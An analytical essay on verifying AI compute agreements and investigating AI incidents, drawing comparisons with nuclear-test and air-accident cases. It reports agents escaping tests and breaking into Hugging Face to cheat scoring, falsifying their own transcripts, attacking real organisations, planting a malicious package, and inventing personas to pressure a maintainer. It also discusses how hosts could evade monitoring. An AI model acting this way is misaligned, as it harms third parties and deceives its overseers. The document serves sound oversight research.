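
One estimate, based on data from Epoch AI, puts the number of advanced AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but it has located only about 15% of the 20.2 million in specific buildings, partly because it was looking for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to a company, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

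Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment, and say that the method may fail below that. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 chips of the kind in the example above. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the limit of 10^25 operations in 29 days. A site a tenth of that size would need less than ten months. The verifier can't safely ignore small sites, because several working together would need even less time.

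For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret buildings. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Once an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, untracked older chips would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. But the older chips would still work, and 10,000 of them would be enough to break the rule. A smuggler could also divert new chips in transit.

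### People who would know

Secret training on this scale usually needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A host that cheats has to trust its engineers and managers, and perhaps its suppliers, to keep the secret.

Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme run with the host's agreement. The host would regularly send employees to an office that the verifier guards. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the host could not tell who had reported something. Each employee would use a computer, with its screen hidden from both sides' representatives, to read the declarations about her own work. If she remembered a large job in May that the declarations omitted, she could report it without handing over any code.

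Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody intends to reveal it. If ten people must all tell the same false story about what a data centre was doing in May, they may contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and recruit sources without the host's permission.

All three methods could help with every subgoal, including the search for hidden sites. They could also expose a plot to defeat the technical checks, since such a plot needs people to tamper with the sensor or write the fake training code.

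It is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work against a determined government, which could limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal group and watch them closely. If 50 employees visit the verifier's office and report nothing, the host may be complying, or those employees may not know about the violation. Rewards could encourage more people to come forward but could also attract invented accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. Companies may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the programming and research, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

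### What exists now

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, while most of the technical ones still need research.

| Layer | What exists | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure boot and confidential computing in some commercial chips; limited signed statements about how a model was made | Records that a host cannot leave incomplete; chips that rival governments both trust |
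| Network taps | Off-the-shelf parts, detailed designs and pilot systems | Taps on the links between chips; proof from traffic that only declared work took place |
| Sensors, with re-execution | Power meters; re-execution in experiments | Reliable conversion of power into operations; defences against fake training code; computers for re-runs that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Programmes with legal protection and rewards in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a government |
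| Interviews | Long use by inspectors in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a government |
| National intelligence | Agencies that already collect it | Ways to convince other governments without exposing sources |

Several groups were building prototypes in 2026, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of them. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputing a model's outputs to see whether they match the originals. Lucid Computing has put verification equipment on racks of servers with H100 chips, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

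These prototypes are still far from a system that could monitor a country. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates a tap in software, Amodo's assessment of the engineering tasks ahead rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. *Fides* covers only inference, or running a finished model. A reply in the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* recommends starting with inference, and auditing models after training until methods for checking the training itself are ready. Checking inference could still help with the rule on training if a host can show that its chips spent all month answering customers' questions, leaving no time for training. It would not help with a data centre that the host uses for both inference and training.

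The main reviews agree that the technical methods are not ready, but they differ on what to do in the meantime. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most methods needed years of work and that ruling out large training runs would be difficult even in known data centres. They were hopeful about agreements in general because physical access could often replace missing technology, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and interviews to provide some assurance early on, but think hosts could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research improves them.

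Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. In making this estimate, they assume that hosts can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly. In a joint US-Chinese paper from November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how the two countries could do verification research that both trust, and call for more testing with help from public authorities and industry.

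Three of these four papers have overlapping contributors, so their opinions are not independent. Aaron Scher also contributed to the review by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage worked on both that review and the one by Baker and colleagues. The paper by Shih and colleagues shares no authors with the other three, so its caution about the methods is better corroboration. It also has Chinese authors, which is notable. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reported from an earlier workshop of about 40 people that a community working on AI treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. That gap matters because Beijing is unlikely to trust equipment that only foreigners have designed and tested.

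### Is the size of a training run still worth checking?

A more basic objection is that the number of operations used in training is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it use more computing power when it answers. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy for capability.

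The trend also makes verification harder. Suppose that the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. Two years from now, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24, which 1,000 of today's chips could do in about a month. The governments would miss such models if they left the limit at 10^25, but if they lowered it to match, they would have to find sites that use about one megawatt, well below the level that satellites can detect reliably.

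In defence of the rule, an article in War on the Rocks calls monitoring the computing power used for training the most straightforward of the verifiable limits on advanced AI, because data centres and their power sources are visible. This is true of the largest buildings, but the work inside them can't be seen. Baker and colleagues make a better case for the rule. They doubt that any limit could permanently stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and think verification should aim to monitor the most advanced models so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. For that purpose, the number of operations only has to identify most of the models worth examining. If it sometimes picks out a harmless one, the host has to fill in an unnecessary declaration.

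Cankaya's system overview rejects this as too coarse, because the total number of operations reveals little about whether a host is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. It proposes instead capturing evidence of every piece of work the chips do and checking random samples of it. With that evidence, governments could change the rules without replacing the equipment. But the host would have to store records of far more sensitive work for possible audits, including its customers' conversations and perhaps its military's. Governments would be harder to persuade to accept this than audits of only their few largest training runs, which would already be difficult.

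The objection therefore applies most strongly to using the number of operations as a measure of danger. The number could still work as a trigger for declarations for some years, particularly if the governments agreed on regular dates for revising the limit. How far they could lower the limit each time would depend on how many of the older chips the verifier had traced by then.

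## Investigating an AI incident from someone else's records

Parties to an agreement on computing power can decide in advance which records to keep, but an AI incident comes without warning, so investigators have to use whatever logs already exist. Most of these belong to the operator (the company or agency that ran the AI system), the victim, or the firms that carried the traffic between them.

### Reports, records and findings

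A report is the operator's account of what happened. A company's blog post about its own mistake is a report, even if it is candid. A record is what a person or machine logged at the time. A finding is what an investigator with access to the records concludes.

Records can be false, but they are easier to test than reports because investigators can compare them line by line with other people's records. A finding deserves more trust than a report if the investigators chose what to examine and others can check their reasoning, but often nobody can check it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other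 developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out, but readers cannot repeat its analysis.

### Four claims in one accusation

"Their AI agent attacked our hospital" sounds like one claim but contains four, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
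| The harm occurred | Damaged machines, backups, witnesses | Victim | Staged damage, or an ordinary breakdown |
| An AI system did it | The model's transcripts; how the intruder reacted to errors | Operator, and partly the victim | Ordinary hacking scripts, which also work fast |
| This operator ran the system | Account, payment and network records | Operator, cloud and telecoms companies | Hacked or rented servers; models that anyone can download |
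| The operator intended it, permitted it or caused it by accident | Instructions, staff messages, similar runs | Operator | A cover story prepared in advance |

Each claim depends on the ones above it. Suppose a government is 99% sure of the harm. If the harm is real, it thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI system caused it. If so, it sees a 70% chance that the accused company ran the system, and if that is also true, a 30% chance that the company meant to do it. (These figures are invented.) The chance that the whole accusation is true is

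0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 19%

But there is about a 62% chance that the company's AI system did the damage, for whatever reason. That may justify demanding an explanation, but it is a poor basis for retaliation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 logged events. The logs showed that the intruder had reached internal datasets and taken credentials. They also pointed strongly to an autonomous AI agent, because many short-lived machines had carried out thousands of actions. But Hugging Face did not know who was running the agent, which model it used, or even whether that model was a commercial service or had been downloaded from the internet.

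Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. A company has little reason to confess falsely to this, so the announcement was good evidence of who had run the system. It was weaker evidence of intent, because an operator who had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident during a test.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies described materially different routes into the network. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. A later investigation suggests that each company had described part of what happened. AI agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and discovered how to use a malicious dataset the next morning.

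Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI conducting that investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents left for one another in a software cache. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found the cache and used it as a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

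The transcripts suggest that OpenAI neither ordered nor permitted the attack. Each agent was told to break into a test program using one specified flaw and no other method. Some of these tasks were impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat.

To test whether they had the full set of records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a useful test for gaps, although OpenAI supplied both sets of records. Records from two different companies agree on when the agents lost access to Hugging Face. OpenAI's transcripts show this happening on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

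#### Agents that falsified their own records

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments meant to deceive the scoring software, and there was no sign that they were aimed at human investigators. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they could not rule it out.

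Unlike a company that edits its logs after an accident, the agent falsified the entry as the system was recording it, so a hash lodged a minute later would have preserved the false version. The message board has a similar weakness because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of machines that ran it.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and they excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. METR reported that no redactions removed information important to its conclusions, except those it noted, and that OpenAI twice invited the team back to see more data. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) still asked OpenAI in September whether it had restricted the investigators' access.

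The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. They could not rule out that it had misled them. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected its judgment about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

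This may be enough for Hugging Face, which mainly needs to know how the intruders got in. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had good reason to ask why an American company had chosen the dates.

### Incidents the victims had missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

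In the Hugging Face incident, the victim had the evidence but did not know who was responsible. In these incidents, Anthropic knew what had happened before the victims did, and outsiders had to rely on its account for most of the details. One incident also left records outside the company. The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of software for the Python language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, before PyPI's own security software removed it. Investigators could confirm this without Anthropic's help, either from PyPI's files or from the logs of a security company whose credentials the package stole.

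Early reports can be wrong even when the operator is trying to be open. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It found the incident while collecting transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The September account also lists deleted records among the damage to one company in an incident reported in July. The July account mentions stolen credentials and access to a database, but no deletions.

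Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. In September it regretted basing such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they had said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

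A transcript is a good record of the words a model produced and the commands it issued, but investigators need to treat the model's explanation of its own conduct as cautiously as an operator's. Testing that explanation requires access to the model, and an investigator with only the transcript would probably have repeated Anthropic's first mistake.

Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and wide access, including to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. It also allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. These terms are broader than OpenAI's. However, METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents by 23 November, so the public has mostly Anthropic's own account and one published transcript.

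On 28 July, security staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

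AISI operated the agent, so its account is also the operator's own report, but outsiders could confirm more of it than of Anthropic's. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub confirmed that some of it broke the site's rules. Copies held by outsiders matter because the agent had edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Neither GitHub nor the maintainer could show whether the agent believed its targets were real, and AISI calls its own evidence on that point mixed.

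### A spying campaign without technical indicators

A company that accuses somebody else is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had detected that September. Hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic had "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

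Security specialists complained that they could not check Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and the hashes of malicious files that other organisations can look for in their own logs. If ten companies had found the same addresses, investigators would have had ten more sets of records. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint and added that the report gave no hint of how Anthropic had identified the group. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, but accepted that it might still be right. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about how much of the work the AI had done.

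Anthropic wrote in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders had probably seen more than the public. Withholding indicators can also be sensible, because publishing them shows the hackers how they were detected.

The critics' objection is stronger against some parts of the accusation than others. Anthropic was well placed to know that the hackers had used Claude, because it had their instructions and Claude's replies. It had a less complete view of the harm. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the victim's logs might show that an attack recorded as successful in Anthropic's logs had failed. Linking the accounts to the Chinese state required evidence about the people using them, which the report hardly discusses.

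Accusations of copying between American and Chinese companies have a similar gap in evidence. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's logs can show the prompts those accounts sent and the answers they received. To show that the answers were used in training, Anthropic would need the Chinese companies' records, which it does not have. A model identifying itself as Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

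### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Military incidents often leave wreckage, which seems like more reliable evidence than a log. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there the year before, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the troops down. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes.

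The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. This described a capability, and the panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had selected a target in Libya without a human decision, or that one had killed anybody. Many news stories still presented the incident as perhaps the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. The manufacturer, STM, later said that an operator has to choose the target, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

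The wreckage helped the panel investigate breaches of the embargo, which was its job. A drone's parts and markings can identify the type and sometimes the buyer, and supplying one to either side was a breach. But a Kargu-2 has the same motors, camera and explosive whether a person or its software picks the target. If a memory chip survived the explosion, it might show that the drone had no radio link at the end of its flight. That could mean the software had chosen the target, or that someone had jammed the signal just after the operator chose it.

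### Records of human control

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann had already suggested a way to fill this gap in their 2013 paper *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. The treaty they imagine would require a human decision for each use of force. The armed forces would record evidence of that decision as it was made, such as the images on the operator's screen and the operator's commands. They would keep the record secret but give its hash to a treaty organisation, which could ask for the record itself if somebody later questioned a strike.

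The scheme makes it hard for a state to invent a human decision after a scandal. If witnesses film a strike at 14:20 and the state lodged no record of it, the state has breached the treaty. If it did lodge one, investigators could compare the images in the record with the witnesses' video.

The scheme works less well against a state that plans its violation. Autonomous drones also film their targets, so the state could combine real footage with a false entry showing that an officer pressed a button. Footage is difficult to fake, but the state would only need to fake the button press, which is easy. The scheme also cannot show that the officer gave the decision any thought. An officer who approved 200 strikes an hour would spend an average of 18 seconds on each, and every record would still be in order. Armed forces would also object that handing over records of disputed strikes would show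 an enemy how well their sensors work.

No government has a treaty duty to keep such records. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. Their group of experts had a mandate to finish its work on the elements of an instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. At the start of December, no treaty in force specifically limited autonomous weapons, and the convention has no inspectors who could demand the records of a strike.

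### The hospital logs

Suppose state A publishes logs from one of its hospitals. They appear to show an AI agent from a company in state B breaking in at 02:10 and encrypting the patient records by 03:40. State B calls the logs a forgery. What could a third government establish?

An investigation would probably start with the harm. Ambulance crews took patients to other hospitals, staff worked on paper, and the firm that maintains the scanners lost its connection at 03:12. Faking all this would require many people's help. Foreign specialists could copy the hospital's disks and check whether the damage fits the published logs.

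The same disks may hold signs that an AI system was involved. Four thousand commands in 90 minutes is too many for a person to type, but an ordinary script could run them. Stronger evidence would be that the intruder, hundreds of times, read an unfamiliar error message, worked out what was wrong and tried something new within seconds. Even that would not identify the model. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to study and could not name the model involved.

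Network providers can say where the traffic came from. Companies in several countries may have logged the times, addresses and volumes of the connections, and state A does not control all of those companies. They may delete the records within weeks, so the third government has to ask quickly. If the records lead to a server in state B, the company running it may have been the attacker, may have rented the server to a customer, or may have been hacked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran some of their code on a cloud machine belonging to a customer who had been hacked, so anyone who traced the traffic only that far would have accused the wrong party.

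State A might even have rented the server to frame state B. The hospital's logs, the network records and the damage would then all be genuine. Payment details and the addresses the customer logged in from would be the best evidence of who controlled the server.

#### Who should show their logs first

State A has made the case harder to prove by publishing everything at once, because the company in state B now knows exactly which connections it needs to explain and can adjust its own log to match the published records.

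State A would have done better to lodge a timestamped hash of the hospital's logs with a neutral body and announce only the date of the attack. Then, before either side opened its files, it could have asked the company to lodge its logs for the whole week. Entries that matched to the second would support both logs. If three foreign telecoms companies had recorded 212 connections and the company's log showed none, that log would be false or incomplete.

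Hashes that the company had been lodging every hour would be better still, because it would have had little time to rewrite the log.

#### Access to the operator

Intent is the hardest thing for an outside investigator to establish. They would want to see the agent's instructions, the company's internal messages and transcripts of similar runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

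Suppose the recorded instructions were only "find vulnerable servers in our client's network", and a configuration error apparently let the agent reach the hospital. The investigator could run the same model with the same instructions 100 times in a copy of the network. If it attacked the hospital in 40 runs, an accident would be plausible. If it never did, the investigator would look harder for evidence that someone had removed an instruction.

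Such reruns need careful interpretation, because a model can behave differently in a simulation and its choices vary between runs. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by chance.

State B may refuse access altogether. An innocent government might do the same to protect its companies' models or its intelligence methods, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Without access, state A could still prove the harm and perhaps trace the attack to a server in state B, but it would have little evidence of whether anyone had ordered the attack.

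### The comparison with air accidents

Governments have rules for investigating plane crashes, which pose some of the same problems. But after the Hugging Face attack, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. The laws that require companies to report AI incidents do not create such a body.

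Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The states where it was registered, operated, designed and built may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage and the recorders. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. The investigation aims to prevent further accidents, and the rules separate it from any attempt to assign blame. This separation encourages people to talk. Manufacturers contribute engineers because they know the aircraft best, but the investigating authority decides what to examine and writes the report. When OpenAI was investigated, by contrast, the company set the dates, and the investigators could pursue only the questions it had agreed to.

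Air accident investigators also have flight recorders, which regulators require before an aircraft may carry passengers. An aircraft cannot alter its recorder's data, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so an AI equivalent would have to run on separate equipment that the agent cannot reach. It would also need a standard format so that foreign investigators could read it.

It is less clear which state should lead an AI investigation than an air crash investigation. An aircraft's wreckage usually lies in one country, but here the hospital is in state A, the server is in state B, and the model's developer may be in a third country. An agreement could give each of these states a representative, as Annex 13 does for air accidents, and let a neutral state take charge when the operator is a suspect.

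Under air-accident rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, even if that country is a suspect. Iran therefore led the investigation into Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which its armed forces shot down near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied the shootdown for three days. Specialists in France read the flight recorders that July with representatives of other governments present. Iran's final report, in 2021, blamed mistakes by the crew of an air defence unit. Canada and Ukraine rejected that explanation as unsupported, because the evidence for it was in the Iranian military's own records, which Canadian and Ukrainian investigators had no right to see.

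## How much proof is enough, and who decides

The standard of proof that Canada and Ukraine apply determines how much more evidence they would need before accepting Iran's explanation for flight 752. Courts, inspectors and governments apply very different standards.

### Courts, fact-finders and treaties

In a criminal court, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to turn this into a percentage, but it is the strictest standard in common use, because the accused may go to prison. The Dutch court in the MH17 case was sure that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft, but still acquitted one of the four defendants.

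The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which names those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, needs only "reasonable grounds" to do so. OPCW (2023) describes this as "a sufficient and reliable body of information" and calls it the usual standard for international fact-finding. The IIT can use a lower standard because it cannot convict a person or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. It leaves those decisions to courts and the OPCW's member states.

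American debates about arms treaties use two other terms, "adequate" and "effective" verification. The Carter administration promised adequate verification when it defended SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting US and Soviet missiles. This meant that the United States would notice any cheating large enough to affect the military balance in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded effective verification and presented it as stricter. But Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined it in almost the same way to the Senate in 1988, as detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit.

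Courts apply a standard of proof to one accusation after the evidence is in, whereas adequacy is a judgment about a whole monitoring system, usually made before anyone has cheated. It depends on how large a violation could escape notice, so an adequate system can still fail to prove a particular small violation. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, treats how much verification is needed as partly a political matter, since total certainty is impossible and somebody has to decide what scale of cheating would be significant. For a limit on AI training, governments would have to decide how many undeclared operations they could tolerate and how quickly a verifier should find a larger number.

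### The cost of being wrong

One way to choose a standard is to compare the two possible mistakes. Call the harm of acting against an innocent host F, for false accusation, and the harm of failing to act against a guilty one M, for missed violation. If p is the probability that the host is guilty, acting makes sense when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes F ten times as large as M, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

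A government that suspects another of secretly training an AI model has more options than a criminal court. The table gives invented values for five of them.

| Response | F : M | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately for an explanation | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Demand an inspection | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Accuse the host publicly | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Impose sanctions | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Destroy the data centre | 19 : 1 | 95% |

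M is relatively small in the last two rows because a government that decides against sanctions or an attack can still take a milder step. In the hospital logs example, there was a 62% chance that the accused company's AI system had done the damage. On the table's figures, that would justify a demand for inspection and even a public accusation, but not sanctions.

The first response to an alarm has to take little effort and stop short of an accusation. Most alarms will be false, and a treaty that treated every one as an accusation would soon collapse. Suppose a verifier checks 200 data centres every month, and 1% of its checks wrongly suggest a violation. It will have about 24 false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation a year and the verifier has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 28 will be real.

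Governments have to choose the values in the formula themselves. A country that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI will set M very high and want to act on slight evidence. The rival, which would suffer from a false accusation, will set F very high. They can agree on the probability of a violation and still disagree about what to do.

### The tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the nuclear test ban treaty. China called the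 charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at the Lop Nur test site in western China. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

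The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. The network can identify test explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Neither Washington nor Beijing has claimed that anybody forged the recording.

#### What the signal can show

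An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake makes rock slide along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves from an alleged secret Chinese nuclear test were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But a natural earthquake can look the same from one direction, and there was only one good recording. Ben Dando of NORSAR said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the evidence was not conclusive either way.

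The signal was also tiny. China's ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Ground motion increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR estimated the size of the alleged explosion at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. If there was an explosion, its real size could differ, depending on whether there was a cavity and on the type of surrounding rock.

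| Assumption | Reduction in apparent size | Real size |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, best result on record | 70 times | 210–1,050 tonnes |

Specialists disagree about which row of the table fits the site. Liang points out that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, describes the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling.

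The same signal could therefore have come from a small earthquake, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive or a nuclear test of several hundred tonnes. Decoupling is a real technique, but it makes the accusation hard to disprove, because the accuser can treat a weak signal as a sign of concealment.

#### Other evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of one group of tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence of innocence, because the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave no visible change. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces, which would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

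In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for weak signals resembling those of known events in the region. The search found 12 events on 22 June, and 30 over three days. Two-thirds of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests that most were blasts at mines and other industrial sites. An analyst would still have to confirm the events, but small tremors seem to be common in the region.

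The German research institute SWP took the accusation more seriously. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) suggests that the first signal came from an explosion in a cavity beneath the test site and the second from the cavity collapsing. Both signals would then have come from the same place, but the two locations published by the CTBTO are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The published locations do not support SWP's explanation, but they do not rule it out either, because estimates from so little data can be wrong by tens of kilometres.

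The United States may have better evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was other intelligence. Secrecy also made it difficult for the United States to support its accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the US government gave no detailed public explanation until November 2018, years after its first complaints, because it wanted to protect its sources. Russia used the delay to argue that there was no proof. Secret evidence may justify a government's own precautions, but other governments cannot assess it.

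#### The missing inspection

The test ban treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion, but only once the treaty is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, including by the United States and China. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve an inspection. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not cover both of the CTBTO's locations.

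Inspectors would also have to work quickly, because some of the best evidence would last only weeks, as network records do in an AI incident. They would listen for aftershocks and test the soil for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so there would have been none left to find by the time DiNanno spoke, more than five and a half years after the event.

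Member states would still have had to judge the event after receiving an inspection report, because, as Osugi notes, the treaty leaves the final judgement to them. They might also disagree about what the treaty bans. The United States says that it bans any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the text contains no agreed definition of a test.

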